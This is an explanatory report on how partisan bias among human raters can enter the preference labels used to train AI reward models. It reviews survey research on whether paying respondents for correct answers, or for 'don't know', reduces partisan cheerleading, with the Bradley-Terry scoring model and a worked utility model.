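# Do cash incentives for correct answers reduce partisan bias in human preference labels used to train AI reward models?

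## Preference labels, reward models and partisan bias

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare answers. A rater reads a question and two responses written by a language model, then records which response is better. That record is a preference label. The company uses a large number of these labels to train a second model, called the reward model, which scores any response, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

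Some of the questions concern politics, and raters' own political views may influence their labels. Survey researchers faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. Even on factual questions about the economy, American Democrats and Republicans tend to give the congenial answer, one that reflects well on their own party or badly on the other. The difference shrinks when respondents earn money for each answer that matches an answer key, the set of answers that the payer treats as correct. Researchers call this treatment pay-for-correct. It may not have the same effect on preference labels, especially because many comparisons between two responses have no correct answer.

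### How a rater produces a label

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected preference labels for one of its models, in more detail than most developers give. Raters wrote a prompt, and two variants of the model each produced a response, with different randomness settings to make the responses more varied. Raters then had to choose the better response using written criteria and rate how much better it was, on a four-point scale from significantly better to negligibly better or unsure. Meta gave them separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It gathered the labels in weekly batches because each improved version of the chatbot wrote somewhat different text, and the reward model needed labels for the new text. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in total.

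Some other developers use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce these grades to a binary choice between responses before training. Lambert also writes that the AI company usually signs a contract with a data vendor, and the two agree on instructions that can be long and cover many corner cases. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver labels over six weeks, with a good part of the early batches discarded. So the vendor often pays the raters, and a new pay scheme would need its cooperation.

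Suppose a prompt asks how unemployment changed under a recent Democratic president, and the official rate fell from 8 percent to 5 percent over the president's term. Response A gives those figures correctly, but it also gushes about a remarkable recovery and credits the president for it. Response B incorrectly gives the fall as 8 percent to 7, but its tone is dry, and it adds that presidents have limited control over the job market. The rater has to pick one response, although A is more accurate and B is arguably more measured.

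The procedure does not require the chosen response to be correct. Lambert points out that it only has to be better than the alternative, and that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair in which both responses are wrong.

### From labels to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

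P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability.

Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B, so a label for B changes the scores more. Touvron and colleagues also required the reward model to separate the two scores by a wider margin when a rater had called the winner significantly better. A strong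 preference therefore moves the scores further than a weak one, whatever the rater's reason for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that Democratic raters choose A 80 percent of the time and Republican raters 40 percent. The partisan gap, the difference between the average Democratic and the average Republican answer on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4. If half the raters belong to each party, A wins 60 percent of the labels, and a reward model that fitted this one pair exactly would score A 0.41 higher than B. A's lead would grow to 1.39 if all the raters were Democrats, but if all were Republicans, B would lead by 0.41 and training would push the chatbot toward B, the response with the wrong figure.

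In practice, reward models generalise across many prompts rather than fitting each pair separately. The same basic problem remains, because the score doesn't record why a rater chose one answer over another. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and even the screen layout as influences on that single score. The developer then optimises the language model heavily to raise it.

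*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a language model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a newer kind of reward model that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on an earlier model in the same family, cites evidence that such "generative" reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models. Generative models still learn by matching rankings in preference data, so partisan bias in the labels can affect them in much the same way.

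### How much of this still comes from people

A language model can also compare responses. Developers call this AI feedback, and it is far cheaper than hiring raters. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, models became able to judge other models' outputs reliably with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In one version of AI feedback, constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to pairs of responses.

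The current division of work between people and machines is not public. Lambert writes in his textbook that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown, and no source gives a credible percentage. But human comparisons have clearly lost their central place, a change Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, followed a three-step recipe whose second step was training a reward model on human comparisons. By 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek relied mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In 2026 several labs train a set of specialist models and then teach one general model to imitate them.

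These recipes still use human labels, and NVIDIA is the best-documented case. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports training its reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of human labels; a portion of the public votes from the comparison site Arena; and some machine-generated safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses that mixture. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps RLHF as a separate stage after the training on checkable tasks, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported newly collected preference data for the specialist teacher responsible for chat.

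This matters more for political prompts than the shrinking share suggests. Developers still need somebody's judgement for these prompts, because a program can't check whether a paragraph about a president is fair the way it can check a sum. AI feedback probably doesn't avoid the problem either, since the judging model has often been trained on human preferences itself.

### What outsiders can learn about raters

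According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Companies and their vendors normally keep the instructions to raters private. OpenAI made a rare exception in 2022 when it released its instructions for InstructGPT.

Even the more open projects disclose little about pay. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents the NVIDIA labels, names Scale AI and Translated as the two vendors that managed the raters. It describes Scale AI's pay as fair, competitive and dependent on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but gives no rate. For Google's Gemini models, *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found only broad statements about good practice, and nothing on how Google trained or screened its raters or on the number of labels.

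*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Twelve of its items concern how a company acquires its data, including two on the instructions it gives data workers and how it pays and protects them. On average, the companies met 31 percent of the twelve. Google met four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. The twelve also cover web crawling, licensed text and synthetic data, so the scores are only a rough measure of how much companies disclose about their raters.

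Academic researchers disclose more, but they seldom report raters' political orientation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of human labelling from papers at the main language-technology conferences. Of 1,901 labelling tasks from 2022 to 2025, only 14 had a reported political orientation for the raters. Information on pay was missing for 37 percent of tasks, and the guidelines were not available for 60 percent. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a missing detail doesn't show that the researchers neglected the matter. Still, without knowing the raters' party, nobody can calculate a partisan gap or find out whether a change in pay has narrowed it.

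### Five reasons for two different labels

In the example of the two responses on unemployment, a Democrat picks A and a Republican picks B. At least five different things could explain their choices, and each would produce the same labels.

The Republican may know that the rate fell to 5 percent but pick B anyway, because picking A would feel like supporting the other side and he loses nothing by answering wrongly. Knowingly giving an answer one does not believe is called misreporting, or partisan cheerleading.

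Or perhaps he doesn't remember the figure and tries to work it out. He recalls a plant that closed in his county and a speech about jobs going abroad, but not the hiring that came later, though he read about it at the time. He concludes that a small fall sounds about right. He isn't lying, but his party loyalty has influenced which memories he drew on. This is called congenial inference. The Democrat may have done the same and reached the right figure by luck, so a label can be both correct and biased. Survey researchers group misreporting and congenial inference together as expressive responding, since in both cases the answer is more partisan than the person's underlying perceptions.

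A third Republican is sure that the true figure is 7 percent, because the news sources he trusts have told him for years that unemployment barely moved under this president. He picks B because he thinks it is more accurate, and he would bet money on it.

The two raters can disagree because of their values even when they agree on every number. The Republican may believe that a chatbot should not praise politicians, and that a fawning answer is worse than one that is two points off. The Democrat may believe that a wrong statistic makes a response unacceptable whatever its tone. Neither has made a factual mistake. If the president in the prompt were a Republican, each might well prefer the other's principle, though some people apply such principles regardless of party.

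Where instructions are open to interpretation, raters may interpret them partly according to their party. OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, which Coyne (2026) discusses in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could reasonably wonder whether this meant the company's idea of harmless, the community's or her own. Developers have differed on this. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when they selected raters they counted agreement with their own labels in a candidate's favour. Anthropic, in its early work, mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that told 3,603 raters in five countries to go by their individual opinion rather than an outside rubric. A Democrat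 might think "harmless" rules out false statistics while a Republican thinks it rules out political slant, even if both are sincerely trying to follow the instructions.

Paying raters for correct answers can reduce only some of the partisan differences in preference labels. Raters who know the right answer but give the partisan one have a reason to stop, because they now lose money by doing so. Raters who remember facts selectively might think harder, though that won't always make them more accurate. Raters who sincerely believe a wrong answer are already giving their best one, so payment won't change it unless they look up the fact or guess what the payer wants to hear. If they guess, their labels change but their beliefs don't. When raters differ in values, such as how much tone should matter relative to factual accuracy, there is no correct answer to reward, and an answer key would only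 impose the payer's view. When the instructions are unclear, an answer key might eventually teach raters which standard the company has in mind, but a clearer sentence in the guidelines would do that for less money.

The case for paying raters for correct answers depends on how much of the partisan gap in their labels comes from misreporting and congenial inference, and on whether anyone can write an answer key for the comparisons where these occur.

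## A model of when payment changes a partisan's answer

Misreporting is easier to express as a formula than congenial inference, because the person already has a view of the right answer and only decides whether to report it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) wrote such a formula in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* to plan two survey experiments. It gives the conditions under which paying for correct answers should change what a partisan says, and shows why payment can fail to change an answer the person doesn't believe.

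### What an answer is worth to the respondent

In the model, a survey question has two possible answers. One is favorable to Democrats and the other to Republicans, and members of both parties agree on which is which. The model also assumes that one of the two answers is correct, which would not be true of many comparisons between chatbot responses.

In the model, a respondent's satisfaction from honesty equals the probability she assigns to her answer being correct. An answer she is certain of is worth 1 to her, and one she thinks is equally likely to be right or wrong is worth 0.5. If the researchers pay for correct answers, she also expects to earn the payment, I, multiplied by that probability. She also enjoys supporting her party, and she gets the full value of that pleasure, c, whenever she gives the congenial answer, even if it is wrong.

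Let p be the probability, in her own mind, that the congenial answer is correct. Then:

value of the congenial answer = (1 + I)p + c

value of the other answer = (1 + I)(1 − p)

All terms are on a single scale, so I = 1 means a payment that she values as much as the satisfaction of giving an answer she is certain is true. It does not mean one dollar.

She gives whichever answer is worth more. The congenial answer wins when (1 + I)p + c is greater than (1 + I)(1 − p), and subtracting (1 + I)p from both sides gives the condition:

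c > (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

The right-hand side is the threshold her taste for cheerleading has to exceed. Without payment, I is zero and the threshold is 1 − 2p. Payment raises it by I(1 − 2p).

If p is above 0.5, the threshold is negative. Since c is never below zero, she gives the congenial answer with or without payment. She thinks that answer is more likely to be correct, so she isn't misreporting.

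### Two Republicans and one payment

Suppose the question is whether unemployment rose or fell under a recent Democratic president. "Rose" is the congenial answer for a Republican.

Carol, a Republican, is fairly sure that unemployment fell. She gives "rose" a probability of 0.3, and her c is 0.5. Without payment her threshold is 0.4, which is below her c, so she says it rose. With a payment of I = 1 the threshold doubles to 0.8, which is above her c. "Rose" is now worth 1.1 to her and "fell" 1.4, so she says it fell.

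Dave, another Republican, enjoys cheerleading less than Carol does, so his c is 0.3. But he has little idea what happened to unemployment and gives "rose" a probability of 0.45. Payment raises his threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, which is still below his c, so he says that unemployment rose whether or not anyone pays him.

Carol switches even though she is the keener cheerleader, because switching raises her chance of earning the money from 30 percent to 70 percent. Dave would raise his chance only from 45 percent to 55 percent, and he would have to give up a pleasure that he is certain to get.

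Rearranging the condition gives the payment at which a person is indifferent between the two answers:

I = c / (1 − 2p) − 1

For Carol this threshold is 0.25, so any payment more than a quarter of the one in the example would have changed her answer. For Dave it is 2. If Dave's p were 0.49, the threshold would be 14, and if p were exactly 0.5, no payment would be large enough.

### From one person to the partisan gap

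To apply the same arithmetic to whole parties, suppose for illustration that c ranges evenly from 0 to 1 within each party, and that Democrats and Republicans hold the same belief about unemployment. If they think unemployment is at least as likely to have fallen as risen, all Democrats say it fell, because that is also their congenial answer. The partisan gap is then the share of Republicans who say it rose.

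| Probability that both parties give to "rose" | Partisan gap without payment | Partisan gap with I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gaps are much larger than those in real surveys because the example gives most people a strong taste for cheerleading, so the pattern matters more than the size of the gaps. Payment removes the whole gap when both parties are confident that unemployment fell, two thirds of it when they are as sure as Carol, and only a ninth when they are as unsure as Dave. Payment therefore removes the smallest share of the largest gaps, even though the two parties have the same beliefs in every row.

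Payment also fails to change answers when the parties sincerely disagree. If Republicans give "rose" a probability of 0.7 and Democrats give it 0.2, each side thinks its congenial answer is more likely to be correct, so money gives nobody a reason to switch. This may explain a result described in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. In a study of economic expectations after Donald Trump's election win, the political scientist Matthew Graham offered some respondents money for correct forecasts, and the offer did not significantly narrow the gap between the parties. Uncertainty about the future could also explain the result, because in the model people who are unsure also keep the congenial answer.

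The remaining obstacle is a very strong taste for cheerleading. The threshold can never exceed 1 + I, so with I = 1, a Republican whose c is above 2 says "rose" even if she is certain it is false. A larger payment might change her answer.

As Bullock and colleagues point out, a gap that remains after payment could therefore come from sincere disagreement, uncertainty or a large c. We can't tell which from its size, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as real disagreement about the facts.

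A narrower gap doesn't guarantee more accurate answers either. Payment moves people toward the answer they think more likely, which may not be the true one. If unemployment rose and Carol is mistaken, payment changes her answer from right to wrong, and the gap still narrows. But if cheerleaders mostly know the truth, payment should also raise accuracy. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, therefore consider the evidence for cheerleading weaker when payment shrinks the gap without making answers more accurate. An AI company that paid its raters for correct answers would presumably want accuracy too, so it would have to measure accuracy as well as the gap.

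### Paying people to admit that they don't know

Dave knows that he doesn't know what happened to unemployment. For people like him, Bullock and colleagues add a third answer, "don't know", and a payment for choosing it. The value of choosing this answer is the payment plus a fixed psychological benefit from admitting ignorance, so it does not depend on p or c. In their example, the benefit is 0.5 and the payment is 0.75, for a total of 1.25, while the payment for a correct answer stays at I = 1.

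Dave now has three options. "Rose" is worth 1.2 to him, "fell" is worth 1.1, and "don't know" is worth 1.25, so he admits that he doesn't know. Carol still says "fell", which is worth 1.4 to her.

The general rule follows from the same utility function. Write D for the total value of "don't know". It beats the uncongenial answer when D is greater than (1 + I)(1 − p), which means:

p > 1 − D / (1 + I)

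With these numbers the cutoff is 0.375. "Don't know" also has to beat the congenial answer, so D must be greater than (1 + I)p + c, or:

c < D − (1 + I)p

For Dave the right-hand side is 0.35, just above his c of 0.3.

The working paper mistakenly gives this last cutoff as the ratio D / (p(1 + I)). When p = 0.375 and c = 0.5, all three answers are worth exactly 1.25, so the cutoff for c should be 0.5. Subtracting p(1 + I) from D gives 0.5, but the printed ratio gives about 1.67. The error does not change the direction of the prediction, since both versions of the cutoff fall as p rises.

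The option can change the answers of people whom no payment for correct answers could sway. Among those who think the two answers equally likely, everyone whose c is below 0.25 will choose it. Only data can show how many people resemble Dave. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude in the journal version of the paper that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

However, some people who accept the payment for "don't know" were never cheerleading. Suppose a Republican who gets no satisfaction from cheerleading sincerely thinks there is a 60 percent chance that unemployment rose. Answering "rose" is worth 1.2 to him, so he too prefers "don't know". His sincere answer disappears from the data along with Dave's cheerleading, and the partisan gap shrinks for both reasons. The extra reduction from paying for "don't know" therefore does not measure insincerity alone.

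The payer also has to set the two payments together. With I = 1, a person with no idea of the answer can expect a value of 1 from guessing, so nobody would choose a "don't know" worth less than that. If the payer raised I to 2 and left "don't know" at 1.25, a blind guess would be worth 1.5 and nobody would choose "don't know".

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is congenial inference. The model assumes p is a number the respondent already has in her head, and that payment changes only what she reports. But if partisanship biases the reasoning that produces p, payment might change p as well.

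Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, describe how payment could change a partisan's answer. People who want an answer that suits their party tend to stop searching their memory once they find something that supports one. People who want to be accurate are more likely to keep searching. Motivation can also affect the rule people use when they remember nothing relevant. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may infer that it is high because a Republican is president. If she has more reason to be accurate, she may notice that this rule is unreliable and correct for it, or even overcorrect and guess too low.

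Consider a third Republican, Ed, whose c is zero. He remembers a plant that closed, gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, and answers that unemployment rose. According to the model, payment cannot affect him, because he already gives the answer he thinks more likely. But suppose the offer of payment makes him think for another ten seconds and remember that a warehouse in the next town hired several hundred people. His p falls to 0.4, and he answers that unemployment fell. In the data he looks just like Carol, although he never gave an answer he didn't believe.

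Bullock and Lenz conclude that pay-for-correct experiments cannot distinguish these two cases, and they note that the 2015 article acknowledges the problem. The problem is serious for political scientists because Ed's bias might affect his vote, while Carol's might not. A company that only wants better labels has less reason to care why an answer changed, but it would care about the conditions needed for the change, since Carol can switch at once and Ed needs time to think and something useful to remember.

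Some evidence counts against one form of Ed's story. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* summarises two experiments by Peterson and Iyengar in which respondents could read information from a news source of their choice before answering. Payment narrowed the partisan gap but did not make respondents less likely to choose a source from their own side, so it apparently did not lead them to look for information more even-handedly. However, choosing what to read differs from searching one's memory, and payment could still have affected how respondents reasoned about what they found.

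People can also give partisan answers while honestly trying to be right. Bullock and Lenz give the example of a question about inflation under Ronald Reagan. If respondents remember only that Reagan was a Republican, Republicans may guess that inflation fell and Democrats that it rose, because each group thinks its own party governs better. Malka and Adelman do not count this as expressive responding, since neither group is misrepresenting its beliefs. In the model, both have a p above 0.5, so payment does not change their answers. In practice, payment might still lead them to question the assumption about their party, which would narrow the partisan gap even though the original answers were sincere.

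The model also uses p for both the probability that an answer is true and the probability that the researchers will pay for it. These probabilities can differ when a respondent distrusts the answer key. A Republican who gets no value from partisan cheerleading might be 70 percent sure that unemployment rose but see only a 20 percent chance that the key marks "rose" as correct. With I = 1, "rose" is worth 0.7 for honesty plus 0.2 in expected payment, or 0.9. "Fell" is worth 0.3 plus 0.8, or 1.1. He therefore answers "fell", although he would have answered "rose" without the payment.

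## Survey experiments that paid for correct answers

Bullock and colleagues tested their model in two experiments. In both, a small payment for each correct answer removed more than half of the partisan gap. In a later analysis of many more studies, the usual reduction was about a third.

### Gift cards, small change and "don't know"

Bullock and colleagues ran the first experiment in October 2008, shortly before a presidential election, as part of a national internet survey. They randomly assigned 626 people to a control group or a paid group and analysed the 419 who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve questions, ten of them on partisan matters such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. In the paid group, each correct answer earned one entry in a draw for a $200 Amazon gift card. They estimate that a correct answer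 was worth about 17 cents.

In the 2013 working paper, the partisan gap was 0.118 in the control group and 0.053 in the paid group on a scale from 0 to 1, a reduction of 55 percent. The reduction is 56 percent in the 2015 journal version, according to Bullock and Lenz. The results of the second experiment are the same in both versions.

The averages cover only the eight questions on which the control group showed a statistically significant gap. Some of those gaps were probably significant because chance had widened them. The same chance effect would not appear in the paid group, so the true reduction was probably a little smaller.

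The second experiment mostly avoids this problem because Bullock and colleagues chose the questions based on answers that people gave before anyone mentioned payment. They recruited respondents in 2012 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 795 partisans. People answered by moving a slider that covered a fifth of a number line, and an answer counted as correct if the slider overlapped the true figure. The control group received a flat 50 cents for the last seven questions, while others received a random amount between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer.

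The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 0.145 with the flat fee and 0.058 with payment for correct answers, a reduction of 60 percent. On the change in unemployment under Bush, for example, this would mean that the parties differed by about 0.9 percentage points without the incentive and 0.4 with it.

Another group could also earn money by answering "don't know", which paid between a fifth and a third as much as a correct answer. They chose it 48 percent of the time. When Bullock and colleagues offered the option without paying for it, only 15 percent of answers were "don't know". A randomly placed slider had roughly a one-in-five chance of covering the right figure, so at the lowest rate "don't know" paid about as much as a blind guess would earn on average. People at that rate still chose it 46 percent of the time, either because they could not rule out even a small part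 of the line or because they preferred a few certain cents to a gamble.

With this option the gap fell to 0.028, 80 percent below the gap in the flat-fee group. Bullock and colleagues infer that at least half of the gap that remains with payment comes from people who know that they don't know the answer. However, their scoring gave Democrats and Republicans who chose "don't know" the same position on the scale, so these answers could not add to the gap. If a random 48 percent of answers had moved to that position, the scoring alone would have reduced the gap from 0.058 to 0.030.

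If both parties used the option equally often, the people who still gave a real answer were therefore about as partisan as those who were never offered it. The option removed partisan answers, but apparently removed others at about the same rate. An AI company that offered labelers the same option might lose about half its labels to halve the remaining partisan gap.

### Questions about the economy, and an appeal without money

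Prior and colleagues ran their experiments on nationally representative samples in 2004 (618 completed surveys) and 2008 (1,511 completed surveys). Each survey had five questions about economic facts, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. A random subset of respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008.

They measured bias as the rate of congenial errors minus the rate of uncongenial errors, which differs from the partisan gap. Without payment, 39.6 percent of answers were congenial errors and 28.1 percent were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the bias was 6.1 points.

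In 2008 a third group received no money for correct answers. They saw an on-screen message that the questions had right and wrong answers, with added text in red saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 in the paid group and 9.9 in the control group.

| Experiment | Treatment | Bias without treatment | Bias with treatment | Reduction |
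|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | Gift-card draw, worth about $0.17 per correct answer | 0.118 | 0.053 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | $0.10 to $1.00 per correct answer | 0.145 | 0.058 | 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | The same, plus payment for "don't know" | 0.145 | 0.028 | 80% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | $1 per correct answer | 12.9 points | 8.1 points | 37% |
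| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | $2 per correct answer | 9.9 points | 3.8 points | 62% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | Appeal for accuracy, no money | 9.9 points | 3.4 points | 66% |

If a message always worked this well, there would be little reason to pay raters for accuracy. But the comparison included only 200 to 250 partisans in each group, so the true effects of the money and the message could differ by several points. And according to Bullock and Lenz, a brief request for accurate answers had no clear effect in the 2015 article by Bullock and colleagues or in two studies by the political scientist Adam Berinsky.

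The appeal also did not make answers more accurate. The share of correct answers was 33.2 percent in the control group and 33.5 percent among those who saw the appeal. Congenial errors fell from 38.3 to 34.9 percent, but uncongenial errors rose from 28.4 to 31.6 percent. Some respondents apparently moved away from answers that favored their party without knowing which answers were correct. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 31.5 to 37.2 percent in 2004, but the increase in 2008 was too small to distinguish from chance.

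Half of the 2008 respondents saw versions of the questions that mentioned President Bush. In this half, bias appeared higher, and money and the message had only about half as much effect. The drop in effectiveness could easily be due to chance. If it is real, both methods might work less well for AI companies, because many political prompts name a politician.

Political knowledge made a clearer difference. Neither money nor the message reduced bias among people with little general political knowledge. Knowledgeable people were the most biased without an incentive but, if anything, slightly less biased than others with one. This pattern matches the model's prediction and suggests that paying for accuracy would work better on well-informed raters.

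### A smaller average from 44 studies

A reanalysis published by Matthew Graham in 2026 suggests that payment removes less partisan bias than the reduction of about half that these two articles led readers to expect. Graham collected the raw data from 44 American studies, which together tested 52 treatments on about 71,000 respondents. He scored all the answers the same way, re-estimated each treatment's effect, and averaged the results with a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies.

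The treatments included payment, requests for honesty, and several indirect techniques. Without treatment, the average partisan gap was about 19 percent of the scale. Treatment reduced the gap by an average of 4.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. The 23 pay-for-correct treatments reduced it by an average of 6.0 to 6.3 points, depending on the measure of bias, or about a third.

Graham's average reduction is smaller than the early results mainly in percentage terms. In the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues, payment reduced the gap by 0.065, hardly more than Graham's average. That was 55 percent of the gap only because the initial gap was small. In Graham's data, a similar reduction leaves a gap of about 0.12, as large as the one Bullock and colleagues found without payment.

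The results varied a good deal between studies. Of the 48 estimates of how a treatment affected the partisan gap, 39 pointed to a reduction, but only 20 of the 48 were statistically significant. The largest reductions were between 0.10 and 0.15. The pay-for-correct treatments were more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in their true effects, so payment would reduce the gap by between 0.02 and 0.10 in most settings.

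Even these averages may be too high if researchers tend not to publish experiments that find no effect. Graham told PsyPost that about 40 percent of the published estimates show no effect and that there are probably more such results that nobody knows about.

There is no convincing evidence that larger payments work better. In the 2012 experiment, the partisan gap was 56 percent smaller with 10-cent payments and 80 percent smaller with $1 payments, but 75 cents had less effect than 10 cents. The difference between 10 cents and $1 was only marginally significant. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar also varied the amount in one experiment, but the results were inconclusive. Under the model, larger payments should lead more people to change their answers. Perhaps most people who will change their answers do so for 10 cents, or perhaps the experiments were too small to detect the difference. Very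 large payments could also tempt people to look up the answers.

Graham found no significant differences in the effect of paying for correct answers between studies that used random samples of the population, the polling company YouGov, Mechanical Turk and other online sources. The effect was also similar for questions with two options, three to five options, and six to eight. This is encouraging for preference labels, which usually take one of these forms.

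Race was an exception, with treatments reducing congenial answers by 0.057 among white respondents but only 0.019 among Black respondents. The result for a group of raters may therefore depend on its racial makeup.

The evidence was strongest for questions on the economy, guns and immigration, and among the weakest for questions on COVID-19. But 29 of the 44 studies covered only one topic area, and researchers often used different techniques for different topics. A weak result may therefore come from the technique rather than the topic.

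### Did respondents already know the answer?

A pay-for-correct experiment cannot distinguish Carol's misreporting from Ed's congenial inference, so researchers have tried several other designs.

One of the clearest examples of misreporting comes from a study that did not pay for correct answers. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which photograph showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but Trump had claimed otherwise. Bullock and Lenz report that 15 percent of Trump voters answered incorrectly, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters. Selective memory can't easily explain the difference, because respondents could see the answer in the photographs.

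The task also resembles preference labelling because people compared two items side by side. The results show that some partisans will choose the wrong item even when the right one is obvious, but not whether payment would have stopped them.

Republican politicians attacked voting by mail during the 2020 campaign. Afterwards, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans whose voting records showed that they usually voted by mail told a survey that they usually voted in person. Graham's reanalysis counted only people who had used the same voting method in four elections, to make honest forgetting less likely.

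A month before the 2012 presidential election, the government announced a large drop in unemployment. Republicans then became more likely to say that unemployment had risen. The news might have reminded them of bad things about the economy, but Bullock and Lenz consider cheerleading the more likely explanation.

Payment can help separate misreporting from congenial inference if respondents learn about it late enough. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood announced the payment only after respondents had read the question. By then, partisanship could already have influenced what they believed, so the money should mainly affect what they reported. Respondents could still reconsider after hearing about the money, though. The design also works only for the first question, because respondents may expect payment on later questions and reason differently as they read them.

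In Peterson and Iyengar's work, paying for correct answers reduced the partisan gap by about a third on subjects such as climate change, gun sales and voter fraud, according to Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*. Payment did not change people's choice of news sources, which makes it more likely that this part of the gap came from misreporting.

Graham compared different kinds of respondents. Strong partisans should be more prone to both misreporting and congenial inference, as should educated people, who are better at recognising which answer suits their party. Both theories therefore predict that treatments will reduce the gap more in these groups. The reductions were 21 percent among strong partisans, 27 percent among weak partisans and 17 percent among people who only lean toward a party, and more educated people did not show larger effects. These results don't favor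 one theory over the other, and they may mean that researchers are missing part of the explanation.

Some false answers seem to be sincere. Berinsky offered some respondents a survey that would be five minutes shorter if they did not endorse the rumor that Obama is a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42 percent of those who got the offer endorsed the rumor, compared with 44 percent of those who did not. The result depends on how much people valued those five minutes, which nobody measured.

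Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether people who said that fraud decided the 2020 election believed it. They asked respondents to be honest, let them bet on related predictions, and ran a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, which hides their view of any particular one. They concluded that nearly everyone who directly endorsed the claim appeared to believe it.

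So misreporting does occur, but its share of the reduction that payment produces remains unknown.

### Looking up answers and guessing what the researcher wants

Payment could also narrow the gap by leading respondents to look up the answers. Suppose one in ten respondents from each party did so, and they would otherwise have been typical of their party. They would all now give the same answer, so the gap would fall by a tenth even though nobody had become less partisan. For this to explain a reduction of a third, payment would have to make about a third of respondents look up the answer.

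Participants in the early experiments seem unlikely to have looked up the answers. Bullock and colleagues allowed only 20 seconds per question and included two obscure ones, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence, to detect searching. In the 2008 experiment, the paid group did no better on these than the control group. Prior and colleagues gave people more time, but their results did not change significantly when they left out the slower answers. An AI company might be happy for its raters to check facts if it paid for the extra time.

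A paid respondent might also give the answer he thinks the researcher believes. For example, Republicans might assume that university researchers want liberal answers. If so, payment should narrow the gap more when the correct answer favors Democrats. In Bullock and Lenz's reanalysis of the 2015 article, payment instead narrowed the gap by 12 percentage points when the correct answer favored Republicans and by 7 points when it favored Democrats. This is evidence against the objection, but only seven questions had correct answers that clearly favored one party.

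The questions also had answers that were unusually hard to dispute. They were mostly about numbers with official statistics, such as the unemployment rate, and researchers can reduce doubt further by naming the agency whose figure they will use. Some researchers avoid paying for correct answers about political rumors because respondents may disagree about which authority to trust. An AI company would have the same problem whenever it had to write an answer key for a contested claim.

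Malka and Adelman raise a different objection. They accept that incentives sometimes reduce congenial answers but doubt that this reveals much about partisanship. In their view, people often use factual claims to justify loyalties they already hold, and can easily replace one claim with another. A Republican who admits for a dollar that unemployment fell under a Democratic president can still say that the president had nothing to do with it and remain just as loyal to his party.

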